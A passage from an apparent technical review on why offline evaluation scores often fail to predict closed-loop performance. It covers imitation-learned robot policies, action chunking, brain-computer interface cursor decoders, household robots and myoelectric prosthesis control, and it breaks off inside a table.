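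Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. A policy trained with squared error drifted further and further from the demonstrator's path. Sending no commands led to larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and in the end this approach did better than every learned policy they tried.

These results are consistent with the log-loss result, which assumes that the learner can make the probability distribution over the policy's whole runs almost match the demonstrator's. A finite set of recordings generally cannot make that possible when the demonstrator's actions are continuous and have no randomness. Rounding the actions to a fixed list of values brings the two settings closer together. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that under log-loss training the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with run length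 if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

Errors do not always grow exponentially. Plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path, because the recordings then show how the demonstrator responds to deviations. More complicated policies, including diffusion policies and policies that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid exponential growth. But if the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from the demonstrator's recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

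### Tiny changes to a network, large changes in reward

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that the growth of small errors matters in practice when choosing among saved versions of a model. They trained networks to imitate an expert network controlling Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, over runs of 1,000 steps. They made the problem as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations, no randomness in the robot or the expert, and an imitator at least as expressive as the expert.

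The loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly during training, but the reward in rollouts swung widely, sometimes from one weight update to the next. The researchers took a version of the network that walked well, moved its weights by small amounts in two directions that training might have taken, and scored each nearby version over 20 rollouts. Across these versions, the held-out loss varied only slightly and smoothly, while the reward rose and fell sharply with no clear pattern.

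Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, causes the swings in performance. It computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so the weights never quite settle. The resulting changes in a single action are harmless, but the robot's movements amplify them over hundreds of steps. A walker close to losing its balance may stay up with one set of weights and fall with another that is almost identical.

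The researchers tried 278 variations of the training set-up. Larger networks, different architectures and standard methods against overfitting did not stop the swings, and neither did an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. Larger batches and smaller updates did help but made training much slower. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

average ← (1 − γ) × average + γ × current weights

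where γ is a small number. Averaging reduced the swings in every set-up they tried and never lowered performance.

This limits how well a developer with hundreds of saved versions, as Cowling had, can use loss on a hold-out set to choose the best one. On Walker2d, two neighbouring versions could have almost the same loss but very different rewards, so a larger hold-out set would not have shown which one walked better. The effect was milder on some of the other simulated robots, and the researchers report that it did little harm on a simulated quadcopter.

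### Committing to several actions at once

Cowling's arm carried out a short sequence of commands before using new images, a common practice called action chunking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this practice can prevent errors from growing exponentially, even though the system reacts less often.

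For the vehicle with x' = 0.9x + u and k = 0.2, a policy that reacts at every step multiplies a deviation by 1.1 each time, so the deviation more than doubles in eight steps. If the policy instead observes the state only once every eight steps, it applies its wrong correction once and plans no steering for the next seven steps. The deviation is then multiplied by 1.1 once and by 0.9 seven times, which leaves it at about 53% of its original size.

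Zhang and colleagues assume that the system is stable without feedback, so two runs with slightly different starts and the same commands converge exponentially. If the policy predicts actions in long enough chunks and carries out each whole chunk, its total error in use is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrator's situations, however long the run is. If it predicts eight actions but uses only the first, the exponential result of Simchowitz and colleagues can still apply, because that result covers policies that react to the current state at every step. It does not cover policies that carry out whole chunks, since they act partly on an older state.

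Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy commands. Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate on a difficult simulated task, hanging a tool on a frame. However, they warn that chunking doesn't protect a system that is unstable by itself.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) questions the usual explanation that chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions per run. The researchers compared chunking with delayed policies, which make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, one at every step, but base each on an image from several steps earlier. They also tried a policy with a randomly varying delay. The table gives some of the success rates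 in simulation, in percent.

| Tasks | Current image, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 longer tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay matched or nearly matched chunking on the Libero tasks, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main reason chunking helps there. The fixed delay was not enough on Tool Hang, where the random delay recovered most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by comparing a chunked policy to an ensemble, a group of models that each predict the action from an image of a different age.

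They also argue on theoretical grounds that old images help because the policy had drifted less when they were taken, so they look more like the recordings. Under their assumptions, the error of a policy that reacts to the current state can grow like 2^H over H steps. With k-step chunks or a k-step delay, the limit is of order (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10^10 instead of 10^30. Neither number is a realistic forecast, but the improvement is the same for chunks and delays.

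Part of the benefit comes from the demonstrators' habits. When people opened a drawer, they paused at the handle before pulling, perhaps to check their grip. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, but a delayed or chunked policy can reproduce the pause. These pauses also made actions easier to predict from older images. But across the Libero-90 tasks, the improvement in held-out error had little correlation with the improvement in success from chunking. On several tasks, chunking raised success substantially even though old and current images gave almost the same held-out error.

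### When feedback shrinks errors

Observing the world more often helps only if the policy responds to a deviation in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. In the example with x' = 0.9x + u, errors shrink when k is between −1.9 and 0.1. Above that range, the policy pushes the vehicle away from the centre, and below it, each correction overshoots so far that the vehicle swings wider each time. Even if the demonstrator is stable, a policy trained on the recordings can still fall outside this range.

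Zhang and colleagues teach a policy to correct small deviations by adding random noise to the demonstrator's commands as the system carries them out, while recording the commands the demonstrator intended. The recordings then contain both the deviations and the correct responses, so no further rounds of labelling are needed. They recommend keeping some undisturbed runs as well, because a policy trained only on noisy ones can learn a slightly shifted path. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method with enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. Their proof requires smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who can recover from small disturbances.

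The low-level controller, which turns a policy's position commands into motor forces, also affects how errors grow. In the standard model that Seo (2026) studied in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, a stiffer controller amplifies errors in the commands, while more damping reduces them. The upper bound on the probability of failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by this amplification, so a team that compares controller settings by validation loss alone can choose the wrong one.

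*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measures how errors grow or shrink on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one movement command, usually about as large as the policy's typical error on held-out demonstrations. Goyal then compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed one, both when the robot carried out the rest of its plan and when the policy replanned at every step. Goyal used the slope of the logarithm of the gap between the two runs to determine whether the error was growing.

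In most situations without replanning, the change in error was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the clear cases, growth was more common than shrinkage, so the stability that Zhang and colleagues assume was seldom clearly visible. Replanning rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage. Much of the growth came in the first few steps, so a short test can exaggerate how large an error will eventually become.

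Goyal also trained a network to predict these results from camera images and joint positions. It could predict whether an error would grow if the robot carried on with its plan, but it was less successful when the policy replanned, because the outcome then also depended on what the policy did after the error.

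## What changes when a person corrects and adapts to the system?

Someone who sees a cursor veer off course can steer it back, and with practice can compensate for the decoder's consistent errors before they cause a miss. A decoder with a poor offline score may therefore work well in use. But people's responses can also make errors worse, for instance when they undo what a household robot has just done.

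Most of the evidence that users compensate comes from studies of brain-controlled cursors, where researchers have compared how the same decoders perform on recorded data and with a user in control.

### Two ways to decode an intended movement

An implant in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, can record the electrical pulses (spikes) of dozens of neurons. Many of these neurons fire fastest when the user intends to move in one particular direction, the neuron's preferred direction. Chase, Schwartz and Kass (2009), in *Bias, optimal linear estimation, and the differences between open-loop simulation and closed-loop performance*, model this as

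firing rate = b + m × cos(angle between the intended and preferred directions)

where b is the neuron's baseline rate and m is how far the rate rises above it in the preferred direction. Subtracting b and dividing by m gives a normalised rate between −1 and +1.

The population vector algorithm treats each neuron as pushing the cursor in its preferred direction, with a strength equal to its normalised firing rate, and adds up the pushes. This works well if the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle. In a small sample they usually aren't, so the cursor drifts towards the directions that most of the neurons prefer.

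Chase and colleagues illustrate the bias with two neurons, one that prefers 0° (right) and one that prefers 45° (up and to the right). If the user intends to move right, the normalised rates are 1 and cos 45°, or 0.71. The pushes add up to

1 × (1, 0) + 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1.5, 0.5)

so the cursor moves 18° above the intended direction. If the user intends to move straight up, only the second neuron responds, and the cursor goes 45° off course.

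The optimal linear estimator corrects for the uneven spread. If B is a table with one preferred direction per row and r is the list of normalised rates, then up to a scaling factor

population vector: movement = Bᵀr

optimal linear estimator: movement = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀr

The second formula is ordinary least squares, which finds the intended direction that best fits the observed rates. In the example, it replaces the two push directions with (1, −1) and (0, 1.41). An intention to move right then gives 1 × (1, −1) + 0.71 × (0, 1.41) = (1, 0), and an intention to move up gives (0, 1), so both outputs match the intended directions. The optimal linear estimator should therefore be more accurate on recordings, where the intended direction is fixed.

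### Cancelling a bias by aiming elsewhere

The population vector's bias is the same every time the user aims in a given direction, so the user can learn to correct for it by aiming in a different direction. The table shows how this works for the two neurons. The user always aims with the same effort, and the speeds are in arbitrary units.

| Wanted direction | User aims at | Cursor moves towards | Speed |
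|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0°) | 0° | 18° | 1.58 |
| Right (0°) | −45° | 0° | 0.71 |
| Up (90°) | 90° | 45° | 0.71 |
| Up (90°) | 108° | 90° | 0.32 |

Re-aiming eliminates the directional error but slows movement, and the cursor still moves more than twice as fast to the right as it does upwards.

Chase and colleagues simulated the population vector and the optimal linear estimator with 5 to 160 neurons. When the simulated user aimed straight at each target, the population vector had much larger errors in direction than the optimal linear estimator. When the user knew the decoder's bias and aimed to compensate for it, the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant, although movements with the population vector were slower. The bias shrinks as neurons are added, averaging less than 10° with more than 20 neurons.

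They then tested the two decoders on a monkey with a 96-electrode implant. The monkey had to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight targets within 1.75 seconds, and the researchers switched decoders about every 160 successful movements. The monkey reached every target with both decoders, along fairly straight paths. As in the simulation, it cancelled the directional bias of the population vector but not the difference in speed between targets. The task did not reward even speed, so the monkey had little reason to correct the difference.

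Chase and colleagues also took the spikes recorded while the monkey was using one decoder and ran them through the other. The paths skewed towards one diagonal, and when they swapped the decoders' roles, the paths skewed towards the opposite diagonal, probably because the monkey aimed differently for each decoder. A recording made with one decoder therefore includes the user's corrections for it, which are wrong for any other decoder. Such a recording can make a new decoder look biased even if the user would adapt to it within a few movements.

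This monkey had practised extensively with the population vector, so a beginner might have adapted less easily. In theory, the best of these decoders is a more elaborate version of the optimal linear estimator that also accounts for how noisy each neuron is and for noise that neurons share, but the monkey gave up on it after several attempts. In simulation, this version needed about 80 rounds of calibration before its paths were as steady as those of the simpler decoders, while the experiments used at most five rounds.

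### Which offline improvements survive?

Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of brain–computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*, compared nine decoders on recordings of a monkey moving a cursor with its hand. The decoders differed in their assumptions about the spread of preferred directions, the shape of each neuron's response, how the neuron's noise varies with its firing rate, and how smoothly the cursor moves. The assumptions about preferred directions and cursor smoothness affected offline error the most, and the other two had little effect.

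The same monkey then used three of the decoders live, two in each of 22 sessions. Two of them, the population vector and the optimal linear estimator, smoothed the cursor's movement by averaging spikes over the last five time bins, about a sixth of a second. The third, a state-space decoder, instead weighed new spikes against a prediction that the velocity would change little from one bin to the next.

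| Decoder | Offline error (squared velocity error, 10⁻² m²/s²) | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 2.33 | Hit targets slightly sooner than the optimal linear estimator |
| Optimal linear estimator | 1.46 | Paths about as long and as variable as with the population vector |
| State-space decoder | 1.01 | Paths about 10% shorter, less variable and quicker to the target |

The optimal linear estimator had 37% lower offline error than the population vector but did not improve live control. The state-space decoder reduced offline error by a further 31%, and this time live control also improved. Choosing the decoder with the best offline score would therefore have meant no selection regret, even though the offline scores were misleading about the other two.

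Koyama and colleagues conclude that users can compensate for systematic bias but are much less likely to compensate for random variation. For example, a user can learn to allow for a cursor that always goes 18° too high, but cannot prepare for one that is 18° too high on one attempt and 18° too low on the next. The evidence comes from one monkey that received no reward for steadier movement. The state-space decoder also differed from the others in ways besides smoothing, but the researchers credit the smoothing because the other differences had mattered little offline.

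### Why users cannot cancel lag

Averaging spikes over a longer period reduces noise but makes the decoder rely on older information. Koyama and colleagues found that averaging over about five bins, or 165 milliseconds, gave the lowest offline error for decoders that use this kind of averaging. They did not test in live control whether that much averaging made the cursor respond too slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues (2011) tested this trade-off in *A Closed-Loop Human Simulator for Investigating the Role of Feedback Control* by varying the bin width, the length of time over which the decoder counts spikes before it updates its command. Bins of 100 to 300 milliseconds performed best in offline analysis. In the closed-loop tests, healthy people moved an arm, a computer turned the movement into artificial spikes, and a decoder used those spikes to move a cursor that the participants could see.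 Bins of 25 to 50 milliseconds performed best in these tests, and later tests with a monkey with an implant agreed with this result.

In a talk on decoder design, Srinivasan (2012) listed this effect of bin width as one of four differences between offline and closed-loop results. Another was that errors are lower overall in closed loop. Offline scores can therefore underestimate closed-loop performance and also lead to the wrong choice of bin width.

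A simple model shows why delay matters. Suppose x is the cursor's distance from the target and the user steers back in proportion to that distance, with strength k. If the correction takes effect after a delay of τ seconds, the cursor's velocity at time t is

−k × x(t − τ)

The cursor responds to where it was τ seconds ago, so it overshoots the target unless k × τ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. The delay includes the user's reaction time, say 200 milliseconds, and a binning delay roughly equal to the bin width. Binning adds this delay because the spikes are half a bin old on average when counting ends, and the cursor then follows the resulting command until the next bin is complete.

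| Bin width | Total delay | Strongest correction without overshoot (k, per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 225 ms | 1.6 |
| 50 ms | 250 ms | 1.5 |
| 100 ms | 300 ms | 1.2 |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 0.7 |

With 300-millisecond bins, the user has to correct less than half as strongly as with 25-millisecond bins, or the cursor will swing past the target. The user can learn to offset a bias by aiming elsewhere, because the bias depends only on the aim, but random variation in the spikes causes errors that nobody can foresee. The user has to see each of these errors before correcting it, and any delay in the decoder prolongs the wait. The user can limit the damage by sacrificing speed.

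Short bins contain fewer spikes, so each command is noisier, and a score computed from a recording counts all of that noise as error. In use, the person can correct much of the noise, and can do so sooner when the bins are short.

A faster decoder also lets the user send commands more often. In *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control*, Shanechi, Orsborn and colleagues (2017) separated this effect from that of seeing the cursor move more often. In two monkeys, more frequent commands significantly improved control even when the screen updated no more often.

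The timing of errors matters as well as their size. In *The Impact of Command Signal Power Distribution, Processing Delays, and Speed Scaling on Neurally-Controlled Devices* (Marathe and Taylor, 2015), people steered a cursor with their wrists while a computer added errors to the cursor's movement. Slowly changing errors were harder to correct than rapid jitter of the same magnitude. Delays often increased movement time by much more than the delay itself.

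Slow errors do more harm because they accumulate. Suppose the cursor's velocity has a random error of 1 centimetre per second. If the error changes independently every 50 milliseconds, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and after a second the cursor is typically 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22 centimetres, from where it should be. If the error stays the same for the whole second, the cursor is 1 centimetre off. Both cases have the same squared velocity error, so they would get the same score on the offline measure that Koyama and colleagues used.

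This fits with the monkeys' ability to cancel a constant bias. Users can easily learn a bias that depends consistently on where they aim, but a slow drift in a random direction has no lasting pattern to learn and moves the cursor a long way before they can respond. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* predicts the combined effect of such factors with a model of the control loop fitted to individual users.

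### When the brain signals change in use

Users may also produce different brain activity when they are in control, even if they try to make the same movement. To calibrate a cursor decoder, researchers have typically asked a paralysed person to watch a cursor move to targets by itself and to imagine controlling it. The decoder learns to map the person's brain activity to the cursor's movements.

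*Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia* (Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues, 2013) compared decoders calibrated on imagined cursor control with decoders calibrated while people actually controlled the cursor. The decoders calibrated during actual control were better, partly because brain activity differed between the two conditions, so a decoder fitted to one was less suited to the other. Adding more data, including newer data, improved the decoders further.

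A hold-out set from the imagined sessions would not reveal this difference. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* attributes the gap between offline and online performance to the close connection between sensing and moving. For example, when someone moves a cursor through an implant, they no longer get the usual sense of where their body is in space.

Calibrating a decoder during use requires guessing what the user intended at each moment. Chase and colleagues assumed that the monkey was trying to move the cursor straight towards the target. They started with a randomly set decoder that barely moved the cursor, recorded one attempt at each of the eight targets, refitted the decoder and repeated the process. Three to five rounds usually gave good control.

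The assumption becomes less reliable once the user has learned to re-aim. Suppose a decoder sends the cursor 10° to the left of wherever the user aims. On the first day, the user aims straight at the targets and the cursor misses by 10°. Overnight, the developers refit the decoder, and its error on the first day's recordings falls to zero. By then, the user has learned to aim 10° to the right, so on the second day the cursor misses by 10° to the right until the user unlearns the correction.

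If the user removes a share α of the remaining error in each round and the decoder removes a share β, the error is multiplied by

1 − α − β

If the user and the system each correct half the error (α = β = 0.5), it disappears immediately, but if each corrects all of it (α = β = 1), the error keeps reversing direction and never goes away. On recordings made before the user adapted, however, the system's full correction would look perfect, while its half-correction would leave half the error.

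*A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (2013) models the user and the decoder as two agents that adapt to each other, using a standard control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In the simulations, decoding improved as both adapted, so mutual adaptation does not necessarily cause instability.

Later research has also studied how decoders can adapt to signals that drift on their own. A neuron's baseline firing rate can change within minutes, and its preferred direction can change over days. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* describes a method that recalibrates the decoder without interrupting the user. A statistical model infers from recent cursor movements which targets the user was probably trying to reach, and the decoder trains on these inferred targets.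 In closed-loop simulations of two months of use, the method did better than alternatives that only try to make new brain signals statistically similar to old ones.

The recent review *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* describes continuous recalibration as essential for everyday use. Recalibration also makes offline scores harder to interpret, because a decoder that learns during use is no longer the model the developers scored, and its next training examples depend on how well it worked.

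### When people have to undo the system's work

The user of a brain-controlled cursor knows where it should go and sees within a fraction of a second whether it is going there. A household robot that acts without instructions has to infer what a person wants, and the person may discover its mistakes only later. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) studied such robots in simulation.

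Researchers tested two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, that learn a household's routine and predict which object the person will move next, so that the robot can move it first. Offline evaluation compares these predictions with a fixed record of what the person did.

In the closed-loop evaluation, the robot acted in three simulated households over several weeks, and the methods were retrained every five days on everything that had happened so far. The adapting user was a language model, gpt-4o-mini, rather than a real person. It received the day's events and the simulated person's upcoming plans, then chose whether to accept the robot's action, undo it, or move the object to where the person needed it.

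A second simulated user, which was scripted, kept to the recorded routine but skipped any job the robot had already done correctly. If the robot had misplaced a cereal bowl, this user moved it from there to its usual destination at the usual time.

The score was F1, which combines missed opportunities and mistakes:

F1 = 2 × saved / (2 × saved + wrong + missed)

Here "saved" counts the actions the robot spared the person, "wrong" counts those the person had to undo or correct, and "missed" counts those the person did as usual. Patel and Chernova also reported net actions saved, which is the number of actions spared minus the extra actions needed to undo the robot's work, as a percentage of the actions the person would have taken alone.

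| Method | Offline F1 | F1, scripted user | F1, language-model user | Net actions saved, scripted user | Net actions saved, language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| GAP (Patel and Chernova's own method) | – | 0.452 | 0.388 | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of the next action | – | 0.651 | 0.617 | 51.3% | 44.4% |

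STREAK had the better offline score of the two existing methods and was also slightly ahead with the scripted user. With the language-model user, however, it created about 160 extra actions on balance for every 100 that the person would have taken without a robot. Patel and Chernova limited it to two actions per time step in this test to stop its behaviour from running out of control, and it would have done even worse without that limit.

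SLaTe-PRO deteriorated less than the fall from 0.634 to 0.216 suggests. Even a robot that knew the person's next action scored only 0.617, because it could not act ahead of several moves that happened in the same time step. SLaTe-PRO's closed-loop score is still poor, at about 35% of that ceiling.

Most of its drop also occurred with the scripted user, who reacted to the robot only by skipping finished jobs and fetching misplaced objects. The F1 score fell by 0.370 with this user and by only another 0.048 with the language model. Much of the gap can therefore arise even if the person's goals stay the same, because the robot's actions rearrange the home and end up in its training data. The user's reactions mattered far more for STREAK.

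Leaving the rejected actions out of the training data reduced net actions saved by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user. Patel and Chernova suggest this was because the remaining data no longer resembled a home in which the robot sometimes made mistakes.

GAP adapts more directly to rejection. It estimates which goal the person is pursuing, such as making breakfast, and tracks how often the person builds on or undoes each kind of placement. If the person has just undone a placement, the robot waits before repeating it.

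Some of these results may reflect how the language model simulates a user. It responds less predictably than the script, and it never switches the robot off, whereas a real person might after repeated mistakes. The ranking of SLaTe-PRO and STREAK depended on which simulated user was chosen, and only tests with people, which Patel and Chernova call for, could show which simulated user was more realistic.

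### Do errors keep accumulating?

Patel and Chernova also proved two theorems about the gap. The first concerns the robot's own errors. Suppose the robot starts with an error rate of ε₀, and each error takes the home further from the situations in the recordings, which raises the error rate by k. After

S = (1 − ε₀) / k

errors, the rate reaches 100%. The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot makes an error at every step from time

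t = ((√(L/2) + √(L/2 + 4ε₀S)) / (2ε₀))²

onwards, where L = ln(1/δ).

For example, suppose ε₀ is 5% and each error adds one percentage point, so the error rate reaches 100% after 95 errors. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,300 steps. This estimate is cautious because the proof uses the initial 5% error rate throughout. If the rate rises as the model describes, the average time is 1/0.05 + 1/0.06 + … + 1/0.99, or about 310 steps.

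The conclusion depends on the assumption that no error ever heals. In a real home, people put things back. Suppose that a share h of the accumulated increase in the error rate disappears at each step. If h is greater than k, the average error rate no longer climbs to 100% but settles at

ε₀ × h / (h − k)

| Share of the increase repaired per step | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100%, after about 310 steps |
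| 0.5% | 100%, after roughly 500 steps |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 5.6% |

In this example, repairing 2% per step is enough to hold the error rate at twice its starting value. Repairing less than 1% per step only delays the collapse. The outcome depends on whether people and retraining repair the damage faster than new errors add to it.

The simulated homes evidently recovered in part. With the scripted user, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK saved the person a net 16% to 21% of their actions, which would be impossible if every action were wrong. This user regularly carried misplaced objects to their usual destinations, bringing the home closer to its recorded state. With the language-model user, almost none of STREAK's actions were useful, which is much closer to the theorem's prediction.

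When a person undoes a robot's mistake, the effort lowers the score, but the correction can also return the home to a situation that the robot has learned to handle.

### When help changes what people want to do

The second theorem is about people whose goals change because the robot has helped them. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs. The recordings contain no omelettes, so the robot gets no credit in offline evaluation for helping with one.

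Let V(π, g) be the value that a person gets from robot policy π when they have goals g. Let g₀ be the goals in the recordings and H(π) the goals that the person adopts in response to π. Offline evaluation selects the policy with the highest V(π, g₀), which we can call π_off. The best policy in use is the one with the highest V(π, H(π)), and the theorem states that

highest V(π, H(π)) ≥ V(π_off, H(π_off))

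This inequality holds because π_off is one of the policies that the left-hand side ranges over. The difference between the two sides is the selection regret, which can be positive even if the person is better off than the recordings suggested. Someone who switches to an omelette presumably prefers it, so the recorded score may be too low for that person and still lead developers to choose the wrong robot.

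Patel and Chernova also argue that the regret is positive whenever people adopt goals that another policy would serve better than π_off. This claim needs a further condition, because changing the policy may change the goals again. Suppose the robot has time for only two jobs. Once the person wants an omelette, chopping vegetables would be more useful than making toast. But if the robot stops making toast, the person has to make it and may no longer have time for the omelette. The original policy could then still be the best one available.

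The simulations barely test this theorem. The simulated user, a language model, could sometimes carry out a planned activity early but could not take up a new one, so its goals stayed almost the same whatever the robot did.

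## Does decoding accuracy predict how well a prosthetic hand works?

Wearers of a muscle-controlled hand can compensate for some of a decoder's errors, as users of a brain-controlled cursor do. Researchers have disagreed for years over whether offline accuracy still usefully predicts live control. Several experiments found almost no relationship between the two, while others found a strong one.

### From muscle signals to movement

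A contracting muscle produces small voltages that electrodes on the skin can record. The recorded signal is called an electromyogram (EMG). Someone who has lost a hand often still has many of the forearm muscles that moved it, so a decoder can use EMG from those muscles to control a prosthesis. This is called myoelectric control.

Abbaspour, Naber and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition*, used a typical system in which four pairs of electrodes around the forearm measure voltage 1,000 times a second. Every 50 milliseconds, the software takes the last 200 milliseconds of signal and computes four features for each pair: the average size of the voltage, the length of its trace, how often it crosses zero and how often its slope changes direction. A classifier assigns these 16 numbers to one of ten movements, such as opening the hand or bending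 the wrist. Using a longer stretch of signal would make the classifier more accurate but slower to respond.

A classifier usually selects one movement at a time, and the strength of the contraction can set its speed. A regression decoder instead outputs continuous quantities such as joint angles, so it can move the wrist and fingers together. Its usual offline score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true angle from its average)

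A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always predicts the average angle scores 0.

### Measures of live control

Most live tests use a cursor or a virtual hand on a screen instead of a real prosthesis. Completion rate is the share of targets that people reach within a time limit, and completion time is how long they take. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the target divided by the distance actually travelled. An overshoot occurs when the cursor enters the target but leaves before staying there for the required time.

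Small, distant targets take longer to reach than large, near ones. According to Fitts' law, movement time rises in a straight line with the index of difficulty,

ID = log₂(D / W + 1)

where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Throughput is this index divided by the movement time, in bits per second. The easiest targets that Hariri and colleagues used were 60 pixels wide and 600 pixels away, which gives log₂(11), or 3.46 bits. The hardest were 24 pixels wide and 900 away, or 5.27 bits. Someone who takes four seconds to reach either kind has a throughput of 0.87 bits per second on the easy target and 1.32 on the hard one.

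Completion time and throughput often leave out failed attempts, so they can make a poor decoder look fast. Abbaspour and colleagues tested nine classifiers, and the one with the shortest completion time (3.85 seconds) also had the lowest completion rate (38.9%).

### Why overall accuracy can look too good

The number of movements affects some versions of offline accuracy. For *On the robustness of real-time myoelectric control investigations*, Waris, Mendez and colleagues (2019) trained decoders on four days of recordings from ten able-bodied people and tested them on recordings made three days later. The table is a confusion matrix. Each row shows how the decoders classified 100 snippets of one movement, with counts rounded.

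| Actual movement | Decoded as close | Open | Extend wrist | Flex wrist | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close hand | 80 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open hand | 17 | 67 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Extend wrist | 1 | 1 | 98 | 0 | 1 |
| Flex wrist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The decoders classified 88.5% of the snippets correctly, but their accuracy averages 95.4% if each of the five movements is scored as a separate yes-or-no question. For example, when asked whether the person was opening the hand, the decoders correctly answered yes for 67 of the 100 snippets of that movement and no for 379 of the other 400. That gives an accuracy of (67 + 379) / 500, or 89%, even though they missed a third of the attempts to open the hand. A decoder that never chose "open" would still score 80% on this question, and with ten movements it would score 90%.

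Ortiz Catalan, Rouhani and colleagues (2015), in *Offline Accuracy*, showed that the large number of easy "no" answers biases overall accuracy in this way. They recommend reporting accuracy for each movement separately, along with recall and precision. Recall is the share of attempts that the decoders recognised, which is 67% for opening the hand. Precision is the share of "open" outputs that were correct, which is 67 / 88, or 76%. These measures describe a decoder's errors better, but none of the offline metrics in the study predicted how well decoding worked in real time.

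### A large drop in accuracy, but a similar ranking

*BioPatRec*, a 2013 paper on a software platform for muscle decoders, reports an average offline accuracy of 91.2% and a real-time accuracy of 65.3%. The real-time figure covers only movements that people completed, so it leaves out the worst attempts. With all movements included, the gap between offline accuracy (89.1%) and the share of movements people completed (80.4%) was smaller.

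Abbaspour and colleagues used the same platform to compare nine classifiers on fifteen able-bodied people. In the live test, participants held each movement until the classifier had recognised it 20 times or ten seconds had passed.

| Classifier | Offline accuracy | Real-time accuracy | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 97.9% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Maximum likelihood estimation | 97.0% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
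| Decision tree | 92.2% | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 91.7% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Support vector machine | 84.8% | 43.0% | 47.3% |
| Regulatory feedback network | 81.0% | 60.9% | 64.2% |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 70.3% | 47.6% | 55.1% |
| Supervised self-organising map | 64.6% | 35.5% | 42.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.1% | 33.3% | 38.9% |

Every classifier lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy in live use. Part of the drop probably comes from how the researchers computed the offline score. They shuffled the snippets before dividing them into training and test sets. Neighbouring snippets share 150 of their 200 milliseconds, so many test snippets must have overlapped with training ones.

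The offline ranking was much more reliable. Offline accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with completion rate and 0.80 with real-time accuracy. Choosing the option with the highest offline accuracy gave a completion rate only 1.1 percentage points below the best available.

The support vector machine was the main exception. It beat the regulatory feedback network offline but completed 17 percentage points fewer movements. Slow computation, the explanation Abbaspour and colleagues suggest, seems unlikely because the support vector machine took 2.4 milliseconds per decision and linear discriminant analysis, which did very well, took 2.2. Speed is a more plausible problem for non-negative matrix factorisation, which needed 287 milliseconds per decision when a new window arrived every 50 milliseconds.

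The best-known negative result for regression decoders comes from a 2014 experiment by Jiang and colleagues. *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change* compared three algorithms and found little correlation between offline and live performance. Participants generally achieved good live control, including some whose offline scores were below 40%.

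### Making decoders worse on purpose

Hinson, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Evaluation Matters*, reached a different conclusion by deliberately varying the quality of the decoders. Twelve non-disabled people each used three neural networks, with offline R² values of about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Better offline scores went with better live results on every measure:

| Live measure | Correlation with offline R² |
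|---|---|
| Completion rate | 0.66 |
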